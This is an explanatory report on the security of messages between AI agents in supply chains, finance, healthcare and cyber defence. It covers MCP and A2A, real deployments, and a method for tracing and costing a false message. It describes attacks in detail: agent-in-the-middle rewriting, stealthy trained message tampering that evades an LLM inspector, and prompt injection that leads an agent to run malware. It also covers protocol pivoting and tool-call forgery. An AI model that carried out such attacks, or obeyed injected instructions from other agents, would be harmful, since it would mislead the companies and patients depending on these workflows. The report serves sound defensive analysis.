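# Multi-agent AI systems in supply chains, finance, healthcare and cyber defence: the security of their communication

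## What the agents are and what they send one another

Multi-agent AI systems are groups of programs, each built on a language model, that divide a task and send one another messages about it. Companies have begun to use them for work that used to pass between clerks, analysts and older software, such as booking a shipment, finding out why a payment is stuck, comparing a patient's chart with an insurer's rules, or sorting real network alarms from false ones. The messages carry forecasts, orders, medical findings and instructions, and the program that receives one often acts on it before any person has read it. The security of the system therefore depends on the messages as well as on the programs.

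### Agents, workflows and authority

An agent is a program that pursues a task by reading inputs, using tools and sending messages. It is usually built on a language model, and occasionally on another kind of learned model. Suppose a warehouse manager emails a request for 400 cartons of gloves by Friday. An intake agent reads the email and reduces it to an item, a quantity and a date. A checking agent compares these details with the stock and the month's budget, then approves the request or sends it back. Once the request is approved, an ordering agent places the order with a supplier.

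Together they form a multi-agent system. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines one as at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The agents in the glove example would meet this definition even if they all ran on the same language model, but a program that plans, criticises and verifies its own draft is a single agent, however many times it calls a model. The boundary between participants matters because a check inside one agent may miss problems that arise between two.

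The workflow is the chain from first input to final action. In this example it runs from the manager's email to the supplier's delivery, and it includes the mail server, the stock database and anyone who approves the purchase. Some workflows have an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that assigns tasks to the other agents and collects their results. Shared state is the memory, records or summaries that several agents read and write, such as an order record that they all update.

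Topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. If the intake agent passes its summary to the checking agent, and the checking agent passes its approval to the ordering agent, the topology is a chain. If all messages go through an orchestrator, the topology is a star. The orchestrator is then a convenient place to inspect messages, but its failure affects every task. Researchers also study rings, trees and complete networks, in which every agent can message every other directly.

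An agent's authority is what it is allowed to do. In the example, only the ordering agent can spend money. The intake agent has no authority over purchases, but its summary determines what the ordering agent buys. If the summary reads 4,000 instead of 400 and the checking agent finds that the budget covers it, the order goes out at ten times the intended size, even though the checking and ordering agents have both done their jobs. More generally, Yang and colleagues note that the impact of an attack depends on the authority that can be reached through an agent. A list of each agent's own permissions will therefore understate the danger from agents at the start of the chain.

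### Direct messages, shared state and calls to tools

Agents can influence one another without sending direct messages. One agent can write to a record that another reads later. An agent can also call a tool, which is ordinary software that looks up information or carries out an action. The agent then reads the tool's output, so a database reply is also an incoming message.

These routes differ in how long their effects last. A direct message reaches a known recipient at a known time, but information in shared state can influence an agent long after the exchange that produced it, so Yang and colleagues treat the two separately. They also treat tool use separately, because that is where agents turn information into actions with consequences.

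In October 2025, Mike Neill, chief technology officer of the large American freight broker C.H. Robinson, said that one of the company's agents had captured 318,000 freight tracking updates in a single month from one type of phone call. S&P Global (2025) reported that the data then go to a second agent, which updates the company's platform, and that the platform's contents are used to predict arrival times. A wrong location taken from a call could remain on the platform after the call ends and affect every estimate that draws on it.

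The traffic can also be sorted by who or what an agent communicates with. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes communication with users, with other agents, and with an environment of tools and data. This division suits the study of protocols, since each protocol mostly serves one of the three. It is less convenient for tracing harm, because a shared order record would count as part of the environment, and one could easily forget that it also connects the agents.

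### MCP and A2A

Two open standards now cover much of this communication. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents from different makers find one another and exchange tasks. Both are meant to spare companies from building each connection separately, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation.

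The standards complement each other. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a shop whose inventory agent looks up stock through MCP. When a product runs low, the inventory agent notifies an order agent, which contacts the suppliers' agents through A2A. In the glove order, the checking agent would likewise use MCP to read the stock database, and the ordering agent would use A2A to contact the supplier.

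In an MCP exchange, the agent's software sends a request that names a tool, such as a search, and supplies its arguments, such as the search term. A server in front of the tool returns the result. The current version, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date. According to its maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), the main change is that the protocol no longer opens a session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server needs to remember something between calls, it can issue a reference that the model includes in the next request. The tool's name also appears in a header, so a gateway can refuse the call without reading the body. If a server needs confirmation, it can return the call as incomplete, and the client then repeats it with the answer attached. The database company Supabase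 intends to use this to ask users before a query deletes data. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), a post from November, sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

A2A reached its first stable version, 1.0, in March 2026. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed that version for the company's integration software in early November. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), illustrates the protocol with a small example. A planning agent needs a toll-free road route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport, and a vendor's agent it has never dealt with can supply one.

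The planning agent's software first fetches the vendor's agent card, a file that lists what the vendor's agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The card is normally at a fixed address on the vendor's site. It is public, but the address that accepts tasks should require credentials. The software then picks the first connection type on the card's list that it supports and sends its request as a message.

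If a request takes little work, the vendor's agent may reply directly. Otherwise it opens a task with an identifier and a state. The state moves from submitted to working, may pause while the vendor's agent waits for more input or for authentication, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A further message to a finished task produces an error. The client can ask for the state at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or register an address where the vendor's agent posts them. A client that registers an address must check that each update concerns a task it created, and should expect duplicates. The protocol calls the result an artifact, which in this case is the route.

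The client cannot see how the vendor's agent found the route, because A2A was designed to keep each agent's tools, memory, model and plan hidden from the others. This lets companies cooperate without opening their systems to one another, but it also limits what the client can verify. Version 1.0 introduced signed agent cards, which give a client cryptographic evidence of whose agent it has reached, but the protocol does not show the client the map data behind the answer. A client also cannot assume that every agent it contacts uses 1.0. Ghumare notes that a request without a version number counts as version 0.3, and that an agent can offer both versions side by side.

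### What the messages carry

Who would want to read or change a message depends on its content. Logistics Viewpoints' *Secure by Design*, an article for supply-chain managers, mentions capacity data sent to a routing agent, shipment updates sent to an inventory agent and cost signals sent to a procurement agent. The supply-chain message below is based on the first of these; the other messages below are illustrative.

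| Domain | Typical message | Sender | Who acts on it | What is secret | Action that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chains | Twelve trucks are free between Chicago and Dallas on Thursday | Capacity agent | Routing agent, which assigns loads | The carrier's spare capacity and the shipper's volumes | Sending perishable goods by a route with no trucks |
| Finance | A payment is stuck because the account number is incomplete; here is the full number | Payment-validation agent | Payment agent or clerk, who releases the money | Names, account details and amount | Paying the wrong account |
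| Healthcare | The patient has no drug allergies on record | Chart-reading agent | Agent that drafts a prescription, and the clinician who signs it | The patient's identity and medical history | Giving the drug |
| Cyber defence | Workstation 212 is sending files to an unknown server | Monitoring agent | Response agent, which can disconnect machines | What the defenders watch and what they have noticed | Cutting off a machine in use, since reconnecting it does not restore the lost hours |

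Security specialists distinguish four properties of a message. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to read a message can do so, so a rival carrier does not learn about the twelve free trucks. Integrity means that the content arrives as the sender wrote it, with the account number unchanged. Authenticity means that the message comes from the sender it names, so the alert about workstation 212 comes from the monitoring agent and not from an intruder who wants the machine offline. Availability means that the message arrives in time to be useful, so the allergy finding reaches the clinician before they sign.

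A message can have all four properties and still be false. If the chart-reading agent has read the wrong patient's file, its report of no allergies may still be encrypted, unaltered, on time and validly signed. From here on, a compromised message therefore means one that somebody has forged, altered, blocked, replayed or read without permission, or one whose content an attacker has shaped, for instance by planting text in a document that an honest agent reads.

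### How far deployment has gone

By late 2026 several large companies were using such systems internally every day. Most of the public evidence comes from the operators and their technology suppliers, so it is more informative about what the agents do than about how often they go wrong.

C.H. Robinson is again the clearest case in supply chains. A company presentation from May 2026 showed separate agents for quoting, orders and bookings, carrier assignment, appointments, tracking, documents and settlement (C.H. Robinson, 2026). Elsewhere the company says it has hundreds of agents at work in its operations. The National Association of Manufacturers' *AI Supercharges Supply Chain Management at C.H. Robinson* provides some evidence that the agents work together, describing an order-processing agent that works with another that classifies freight.

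BNY, the American custody bank, has what it calls digital employees. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) counted 134 of them in February, alongside about 48,100 people. According to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), one digital employee can be a bundle of agents, which may run autonomously or semi-autonomously. The bank's own platform, Eliza, acts as orchestrator, and The Asian Banker's *BNY posts record results* lists payment validation and trade settlement among the workflows. Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, a supplier's account, adds that each digital employee has its own login and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. The published descriptions don't specify how closely supervisors review the output or whether they do so before or after an action takes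 effect, which would matter a great deal for security.

Healthcare organisations are adopting multi-agent systems more tentatively. Highmark Health, an insurer and hospital group, uses a platform named Apex internally for administration, not for treating patients. Apex reads medical charts, interprets reimbursement policy and checks clinical criteria and billing codes, and a human auditor makes the final determination. Richard Clarke, the group's chief data and analytics officer, presented Apex as part of a move to multi-agent support for staff and said that Highmark was "just kind of getting started" with such systems, according to TechTarget's *AI ROI, agentic innovation in spotlight as HIMSS approaches* (2026).

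The adoption announcements contain much less about cyber defence. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations as industries with A2A in production. IT operations is related to cyber defence, but keeping servers running is a different job from working out which ones an intruder controls. The announcement names no security team that lets agents act on one another's alerts.

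The same announcement's claims about the other industries also need care, because the Linux Foundation hosts the protocol and has an interest in its success. The 150 organisations in the title support the protocol but may not all use it. When A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August, the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) repeated the claim of production use in supply chains and finance without naming a freight company or a bank. Its most specific example was Huawei, which has adopted A2A for traffic between its phone assistant and other companies' apps. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. One developer's automated builds can account for many downloads, so the figure shows growth but is a poor measure of how many agents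 are in use.

Agents that deal with other companies' agents appear to be at an earlier stage, at least in freight. IBM's *When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations* describes the firm's current work there as proposals to build agents for carriers and shippers first, then let them discover each other, and only later invest in a marketplace. This is hard to reconcile with the Linux Foundation's claim about production use in supply chains, unless much of that use connects different vendors' products inside one company.

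Some systems are still being rolled out or have only been announced, and some of these are not multi-agent systems. The insurer Humana began introducing an agent in its call centres in October 2025 and planned to reach all its member service centres during 2026. TechTarget describes a single agent that summarises calls and finds benefit information for staff. CVS Health announced a consumer platform, Health100, for launch in 2026, with agents meant to work across pharmacies, insurers and health systems.

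Many of the experiments on attacks use research prototypes rather than deployed systems. These prototypes include groups of agents that debate an answer or vote on it, and swarms and hierarchies assembled for a test. Yang and colleagues observe that many of these experiments fix the membership, message routes and permissions for the length of a run, whereas a deployed system may add agents, reroute messages and delegate or revoke authority while it works. Whether a success rate from the laboratory applies to a bank or a freight broker therefore depends on how closely the tested arrangement of agents resembles theirs.

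## How a message between agents is forged, altered, blocked or read

Suppose an attacker wants the warehouse in the glove example to order 4,000 cartons instead of 400. They could plant a false figure in an email that the intake agent reads, take over the checking agent, or change the summary as it passes between the two agents. The feasible options depend on what the attacker already controls.

### Four positions for an attacker

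Yang and colleagues sort attackers by where they start. An outsider controls content or services that the agents use, such as a supplier's web page or a document in an external database, but has no access to the system. A user has a legitimate login and can word requests as they like. A member controls at least one agent and can send messages under that agent's real identity, read whatever other agents send it and take part in any vote. An infrastructure attacker controls a component the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the shared memory, the message router or the monitoring software meant to detect attacks.

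Attackers in the same position can have different capabilities. One person with access to a router may only be able to copy the traffic, while another can rewrite it. Yang and colleagues therefore want a threat description to state the attacker's position and capabilities, how long the attacker stays in the system, and whose information or decisions are at risk.

The categories are less distinct when agents belong to different companies. When a buyer's agent hands a task to a vendor's agent over A2A, the vendor's agent is outside the buyer's company but part of the system that completes the task. If an intruder takes over the vendor's agent, the buyer faces a member attacker whose tools and memory the buyer's staff cannot inspect.

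### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result, counting only cases where the attack could have changed the result. Suppose the attacker wants a checking agent to reject purchase requests. Without an attack, the agent would reject 30 out of 100 requests. Under attack, it rejects those 30 and another 35. The attack changed 35 of the 70 decisions it could have changed, so the rate is 50%. Dividing all 65 rejections by 100 would instead give 65%.

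Researchers define attack success rates differently. The denominator may be the number of questions in a dataset, prompts tried or models tested, and some researchers let the attacking program choose its own aim. Two published rates of 90% may therefore describe quite different risks.

### Forged senders and forged instructions

Impersonation is possible wherever a system accepts a sender's name without proof. If the ordering agent makes a purchase whenever it receives a message formatted as an approval from the checking agent, anyone who can send it a message can approve a purchase. Signatures make this harder if the recipient checks them. Replay requires no forgery, because the attacker copies a genuine approval for 400 cartons and sends it again. A2A clients should expect duplicate updates, so a repeated message does not look suspicious in itself.

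Forgery can also happen inside a single agent, between the language model and its tools. Normally the model returns a structured instruction that names a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the tool. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes products in which that software did not check whether the instruction had come from the model. In Amazon's managed service, a remote user with valid credentials could put a tool instruction into the last message of a request, and the service could run the tool without calling the model. The model's safety training and system prompt therefore had no effect.

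Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of Stealth, presented the pattern at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 under the name CoreBreak. Amazon's flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's usual severity scale. The conditions for an attack varied widely between vendors. Google's development kit was vulnerable if an attacker controlled recorded session events or could submit function calls as a user, while Vercel's packages were vulnerable only to untrusted code already running inside the sandbox. All three companies have issued fixes.

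The fix to Amazon's service does not cover Strands, the open-source code that Ingber and Ivgi say the service is built on. The Hacker News found a comparable shortcut in Strands' main branch on 5 August. In April, a developer had proposed removing the shortcut, but the proposal was closed in June without being adopted. An application built on Strands is exposed only if it lets untrusted callers submit structured messages or alter the stored conversation, and an intruder can do only what the agent's tools allow.

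### Rewriting messages in transit

An attacker who can intercept messages can change what a multi-agent system does without altering any of its agents. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, call this an agent-in-the-middle attack. Their attacker could read and manipulate the messages sent to one chosen agent, but could not touch any other agent, message or tool. The attacker knew the task but not how the agents were connected or which models they used. A separate language model read the intercepted messages, judged how well its earlier instructions had worked and wrote new ones for the targeted agent.

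The researchers built their test systems with AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for conversing agents, and ran the agents on GPT-4o. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and two sets of programming problems. On the multiple-choice questions, the attacker tried to shift the answer's letter by four places, so that A became E. On the programming problems, it tried to add a function, presented as a safety check, that scanned the names of the user's files. In separate runs, the attacker tried to make the whole system refuse to help. The table gives part of the AutoGen results, as percentages of all questions in each dataset.

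| Attacker's aim | Chain | Tree | Complete network | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer to a biology question | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Add the function to a program (HumanEval problems) | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| Cause a refusal on a biology question | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |
| Cause a refusal on a HumanEval problem | 86.5 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.9 |

In a chain, the victim's output goes straight to the next agent, and no other agent has seen the original. In a complete network the other agents can object, which seems to help when the falsehood is easy to spot, such as a wrong answer to a biology question. It helped little against the extra function. He and colleagues suggest that the other agents accepted the function because the program could still do its job.

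How well discussion protects the agents also depends on when the attacker intervenes. In AutoGen's complete network, the attack's success rate on biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker targeted the third agent to speak instead of the second. The researchers also wrote instructions at three levels of persuasiveness and used the strongest by default. With the weakest, the success rate in the same network fell to 13.6%. Their statement that the rate exceeded 40% in all cases therefore applies only to the most persuasive instructions.

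They then tried to insert the same function through two existing systems for writing software. In MetaGPT, where specialised agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of tasks, depending on the agent targeted and the dataset. It succeeded less often in ChatDev, where the rate was 45.4% to 55.9% when they intercepted messages to the agent playing the chief technology officer and 60.1% to 69.3% for the programmer. It never worked against the chief executive or the chief product officer. The researchers attribute those failures to ChatDev's rules, which fix the goal and expected output of each phase. This is encouraging for tightly specified workflows, although the rules did not protect the agents that took part in the coding.

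The agent-in-the-middle attack is fairly conspicuous because it relies on forceful instructions. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to make smaller changes over several rounds. The AAAI conference published the work in March 2026 as Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026); the results below come from the preprint. The attacker controls and continuously watches some of the links between agents, but cannot directly alter an agent's memory or instructions.

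The attacking model first chooses a goal that suits the task. In each round it selects which agent to mislead and how, or leaves the messages unchanged. If it attacks, it rewrites the intercepted message, using two similarity measures to keep the new text close to the original. To train the model, the researchers used a tree search to explore different sequences of changes, score their likely effects and record which of two alternatives did more damage. They then adjusted the model to make the more damaging choices more likely.

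The agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B and the attacker on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers arranged the agents as a chain, a hierarchy or a flat group whose members discussed the task as equals. Success rates ranged from 71.8% on programming problems in the flat group to 95.3% on more complex coding tasks in the hierarchy. Training raised the rate on the complex tasks as a whole from 31.9% to 90.2%.

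Yan and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the attacker's goal appeared in the final output. Because the attacker chose that goal, the rates show how often it could achieve something harmful. They are weaker evidence of whether it could achieve a particular result, such as a payment to a named account. The rates cannot be ranked against the percentages in the table.

Yan and colleagues also had a Llama 3.1 70B model inspect the messages for signs of tampering. On their stealthiness measure, where higher means harder to detect, the new attack scored between 67.5 and 82.6, while the agent-in-the-middle attacks scored between 12.1 and 48.5. The inspector judged whether a message suited its sender and the task and whether it contained anything malicious. Such a test is weak against small factual changes. If "twelve trucks are free" becomes "two trucks are free", the message still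 suits the capacity agent and its task. Comparing the received text with the sent text would expose the change, but the inspector would need a trustworthy record of the original.

An attacker's opportunity to get between two agents depends on how the agents are connected. Yan and colleagues point out that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run inside ordinary program code, where one agent reaches another through a function call or a link between processes on the same machine. There is then no network connection to tap, and anyone able to alter the messages probably already has considerable control of the machine. Interception is more realistic when the agents run on different servers or pass messages through a shared broker. Yang and colleagues accordingly group it with attacks that start from a member agent or from infrastructure.

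### Text that one agent passes to another

An outsider can get an honest agent to carry a message for them instead of intercepting one. This usually involves prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The attacker can type the planted text into the agent's prompt (direct injection) or put it in something the agent will read later (indirect injection), such as an invoice, a news item scanned by a trading agent or a referral letter summarised by a medical agent.

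In a multi-agent system, the agent that reads the planted text may be unable to act on it but can pass it to an agent that can. The text can also be written so that each agent copies it into its own messages, which spreads it through the system. Yang and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker splits an instruction into fragments that look harmless separately but become dangerous when a later agent combines them. A filter that examines one message at a time is likely to miss this.

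In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested how readily an agent acts on a harmful request from another agent. They built the agents with LangChain and LangGraph, using 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several open-weight families, all from July 2025 or earlier. The attacker could only add text to the documents that one agent consulted. That agent answered the user's questions but could not run commands. When it retrieved the attacker's text, which contained a command to install malware, it passed the command to a second agent with terminal access, which ran it.

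All 18 models ran the malware in this arrangement, and the user still received a correct answer to the original question. When a single agent read the document and had access to the terminal, 15 models ran the malware. When the attacker typed the request directly, 17 did. Llama 4 had refused in both single-agent tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had refused the command in the planted document, but all three complied when the command came from another agent.

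The 100% figure is the share of models found vulnerable. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the malicious prompt up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, which favoured the attacker. Still, repeated tries do not explain the whole result. The most effective version had a success rate of 100% when the command came from another agent, compared with 77.8% for the best version against a single agent reading the document.

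The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their design leaves room for a simpler explanation. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, and it received the bare command without the urgent, manipulative wording that had surrounded it in the document. A model that would have refused because of that wording had less reason to refuse. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a person send the same bare command to the same agent. Either way, someone securing a workflow faces much the same problem, since the first agent had removed the clues that might have led the second to refuse.

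A narrower tool helped in one follow-up test. The researchers gave agents based on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool that could only check whether a network address responds. An attacker could still make a single agent add a second command after the address. In the two-agent system, however, the receiving agent extracted the address and ignored the rest, so the attack failed with all three models. It succeeded again with all three when the tool was a file-search program with an option for running other commands, which searching for files does not require.

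### The October 2026 disclosures

Reports in October 2026 described similar weaknesses in systems that companies and governments had built. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had demonstrated attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government. According to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a French-language account based on Mohiuddin's report, all six had acknowledged MCP-related vulnerabilities over the previous five months. The account later refers to five organisations, so the count is uncertain.

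In what Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting, an attacker enters through one protocol, exploits the system's assumptions where two protocols meet, and reaches functions available only through the other. For example, an application might use MCP to give an agent a task containing a planted instruction, which the agent might then pass to a second agent over A2A. The second agent could accept the request because it came from inside the company, when it would have rejected the same request from an outside source. Each protocol checks the requests it receives, but information about who authorised a request can be lost between them.

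Some of the attacks led to server-side request forgery, an old web vulnerability in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. The server can often reach internal addresses that the attacker cannot. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, had such a flaw, rated 8 out of 10 for severity. Its web client followed redirects without properly checking where they led, so a crafted path could send it to an internal address. Google added lists of permitted and forbidden addresses, and the toolbox now rejects an unsafe base address when it starts. Rapid7's flaw, CVE-2026-97228, was rated only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

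Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian-language account *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команты через MCP* (2026). He has a good case about how the attacks begin, because they start with planted text that an agent treats as an instruction. Google's fix was also conventional, and would have been good practice even if no agent had ever used the toolbox. The new name is still somewhat useful to whoever assigns responsibility for a system, because a team that tests its MCP server and its A2A connection separately could pass both tests without ever examining the transfer between them.

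### Corrupting shared state and blocking work

An attacker who can write to a shared record can mislead the agents that read it without sending them a message. If the stock record shows 50 cartons when there are 5,000, the checking agent will follow its normal procedure and approve an unnecessary order. The planted document in the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues was a corrupted record of this kind.

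Conversation history is another form of stored state, and it is more dangerous if the software acts on it. In the Strands code, for instance, the shortcut checks the latest message for a tool instruction. If an application let an outsider edit that message in storage, the software could carry out a forged instruction without a model evaluating it.

An attacker can block a message simply by intercepting and discarding it, although the effect depends on how the recipient interprets silence. A response agent that takes the absence of an alert to mean nothing is wrong will do nothing while an intruder copies files. An attacker can also persuade an agent to stop working, as He and colleagues did by inducing refusals. Yang and colleagues cite an attack named CORBA as direct evidence that blocking can spread from one agent to another.

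An attacker can flood an agent with false requests to use up shared capacity. Each plausible request may require a model call, and genuine work has to wait while the agent processes the false ones. Yang and colleagues found little systematic evidence on attackers who deliberately exhaust a multi-agent system's resources or disable the components that control it.

### Reading secrets from internal messages

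Someone who only reads the messages may leave no trace in the result. Suppose the warehouse manager's email mentions that the company would pay up to $12 a carton, although the usual price is $9. The ordering agent needs only the item, quantity and date, but the intake agent forwards the whole email. The price limit doesn't appear in the final order, but an intruder could find it in the internal messages, and the ordering agent might repeat it while negotiating with the supplier's agent.

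A check of the final output would miss this leak. AgentLeak, a benchmark included in the survey by Yang and colleagues, measures the private information that leaks through the channels agents use to coordinate. The survey also covers attacks that reveal secrets about the system itself. MASLeak extracts the agents' prompts, tools and architecture, and CIA infers which agents communicate with one another. An attacker could use that information to choose which link to intercept, given how much the victim's position mattered in the experiments by He and colleagues.

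Access rules for individual agents may not be enough to prevent leaks either. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that several agents can each hold information they are entitled to see, but that combining it can reveal something none of them should know. For example, one agent may know that a shipment is going to a particular hospital, and another that it contains a drug for a rare disease. A third agent that receives both facts may be able to infer that the hospital is treating a patient with that disease. The survey found limited controlled evidence on leaks in which an observer learns something from the timing of messages or the pattern of network traffic.

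### What encryption leaves open

If agents encrypted their messages and checked that the text had not changed, an attacker with access only to the connection between two agents could not read the messages or alter them unnoticed, but could still block them. These measures would address an important part of the threat that He and colleagues and Yan and colleagues studied. They would not protect against an attacker who controls the orchestrator, because the orchestrator has to decrypt the messages to do its work.

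Encryption also doesn't help when the information is already false before it is encrypted, as it was when the chart-reading agent opened the wrong patient's file. If the intake agent mistakes a forged email for the manager's request, it will encrypt an accurate summary of the forgery. The checking agent can then confirm that the summary is unaltered and came from the intake agent, and still approve 4,000 cartons that nobody at the warehouse requested.

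Summaries make the mistake harder to notice. The original email may have had an unfamiliar address or an odd turn of phrase, but the checking agent receives only an item, a quantity and a date from another agent. Yang and colleagues identify this loss of origin and purpose as a recurring reason that a series of individually valid exchanges ends in an unsafe action. The checking agent could catch the false order only if the summary also said that the figure came from an unverified email.

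## Tracing a false message through a workflow

The damage from falsifying the glove order would depend on which agents and records take up the false figure, which actions they trigger, and how long it takes someone to notice. The warehouse cannot estimate it just from knowing how an attacker could falsify the order. A security team can work out the possible damage before any attack by following one false value from where it enters the workflow to every action it can reach.

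### Following one value to each action

The team first lists every message and shared record in the workflow, including tool replies and the descriptions of what each tool does, since the model reads those descriptions before it chooses a tool. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes five boundaries where one part of an agent system can corrupt another: those between an agent and its users, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents, and the outside content the whole system draws on. If the list has no entries at one of these boundaries, it is probably incomplete.

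The team notes beside each entry who can write it. Permission settings show only some of these people, because if an agent copies details from incoming email into a record, anyone who can email the company can influence that record. The team then records which actions each entry can trigger, including actions by agents several steps later, and whether anyone can reverse them.

The table traces a false message through the workflow of an invented medical wholesaler that supplies hospitals through regional depots. An attacker emails the company claiming that the northern depot has moved. An intake agent turns the email into a proposed change of address, two other agents check it, and a dispatch agent then uses the new address for every northern shipment.

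| Message or record | Who can write or influence it | What it can trigger | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email about the depot | Anyone with the company's address | A proposed change | Yes |
| Proposed change | Intake agent, and whoever wrote the email | The two checks | Yes |
| Depot record | Intake agent once both checks pass; database staff | The address on every northern shipment | The record, yes; shipments already sent, only in part |
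| Dispatch instruction | Dispatch agent | A truck leaves with the goods | Only until the driver unloads |
| Delivery confirmation | Driver | An invoice and a stock update | Yes |

Once the list is complete, the team picks a false value and follows it through the workflow. The address of a real but wrong warehouse would be a good choice, because a malformed address would fail the first format check and reveal little. Logs from ordinary runs help, but they show the order of events, not which events depended on which. Yang and colleagues recommend a provenance graph, which links each message, memory update and tool call to the earlier events it drew on. Of the 20 benchmarks in their review that record full logs, only one produced such a graph. Because an agent may receive a value without relying on it, Yang and colleagues also advise testing the suspected path by replaying the run with controlled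 changes.

At every step the team records whether the recipient has independent evidence, meaning information that the attacker could not have written or influenced. The driver's confirmation fails this test because it would report a successful delivery once the goods reached the address in the record. A phone call to the depot would pass if the company had the number before the email arrived. The check must also be able to hold the shipment, because an alert that someone reads the next morning would come too late to stop the truck.

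Finally, the team estimates the time to detection, measured here from when the false record takes effect until someone stops the shipments. The first independent sign may be a hospital asking where its supplies are, and staff then need time to connect the complaint with the changed address. The team can trace a blocked message the same way, by working out what each recipient does when nothing arrives.

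### Putting a figure on the damage

All the figures in this example are invented. The first checking agent confirms that the address exists and can receive freight, and it passes the false change with probability 0.5. The second compares the request with the depot's earlier correspondence. If the false change has passed the first check, the second agent passes it with probability 0.4. The company therefore accepts the false record with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

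The dispatch agent sends 30 shipments an hour, each worth $2,000, and six hours pass before someone stops them.

Damage if the company accepts the record = 30 × $2,000 × 6 = $360,000

Expected damage per attempt = 0.2 × $360,000 = $72,000

The expected figure helps the company decide how much a better check is worth. The larger figure is the loss it would have to absorb if the false message were accepted. Suppose the company caps shipments to a newly changed address at $20,000 until a person confirms the address. Shipments would reach the cap after ten orders, or 20 minutes, which reduces the larger figure to $20,000 and the expected figure to $4,000. The cap also makes the result less sensitive to the estimate of detection time, which is usually the hardest number to justify. If nobody noticed for 12 hours, the loss without a cap would double to $720,000, while the capped loss would stay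 at $20,000.

Suppose the team had tested each check separately and found that a false change passes one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.4. Multiplying these to get 0.2 assumes that the checks fail independently. If both agents rely on the same forged letter, a falsehood that gets past one will tend to get past the other. At worst, every false change that passes the stricter check also passes the looser one, so the acceptance probability is 0.4 and the expected damage without a cap is $144,000. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.2 chance of success, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 0.67.

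The calculation treats each misdirected shipment as equally costly. It would understate the damage from a false demand forecast if each company in the supply chain enlarged the error when placing its own orders.

### When a vote helps

The wholesaler might instead ask three agents to judge the address change and follow the majority. Suppose each has a 0.2 chance of approving the false change and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if two or three of them approve it:

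3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The vote roughly halves the risk. But if all three agents read the same forged letter, and it fools either all of them or none, the probability of a wrong majority is 0.2, the same as for one agent. If an attacker controls one of the three voters, the false change needs only one more vote. The probability that at least one of the two honest agents supplies it is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the company would do better to ask a single honest agent.

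*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) gives one formula for both the independent vote and the common input. If each of three agents errs on a given case with probability P, which can vary between cases, the chance of a wrong majority is the average of 3P² − 2P³ across all cases. When P is always 0.2, this chance is 0.104. When P is 1 in a fifth of cases and 0 in the rest, it is 0.2. Voting can also make a persuasive attack more likely to succeed. If a forged letter fools each agent independently with probability 0.8, the majority is wrong with probability 0.896.

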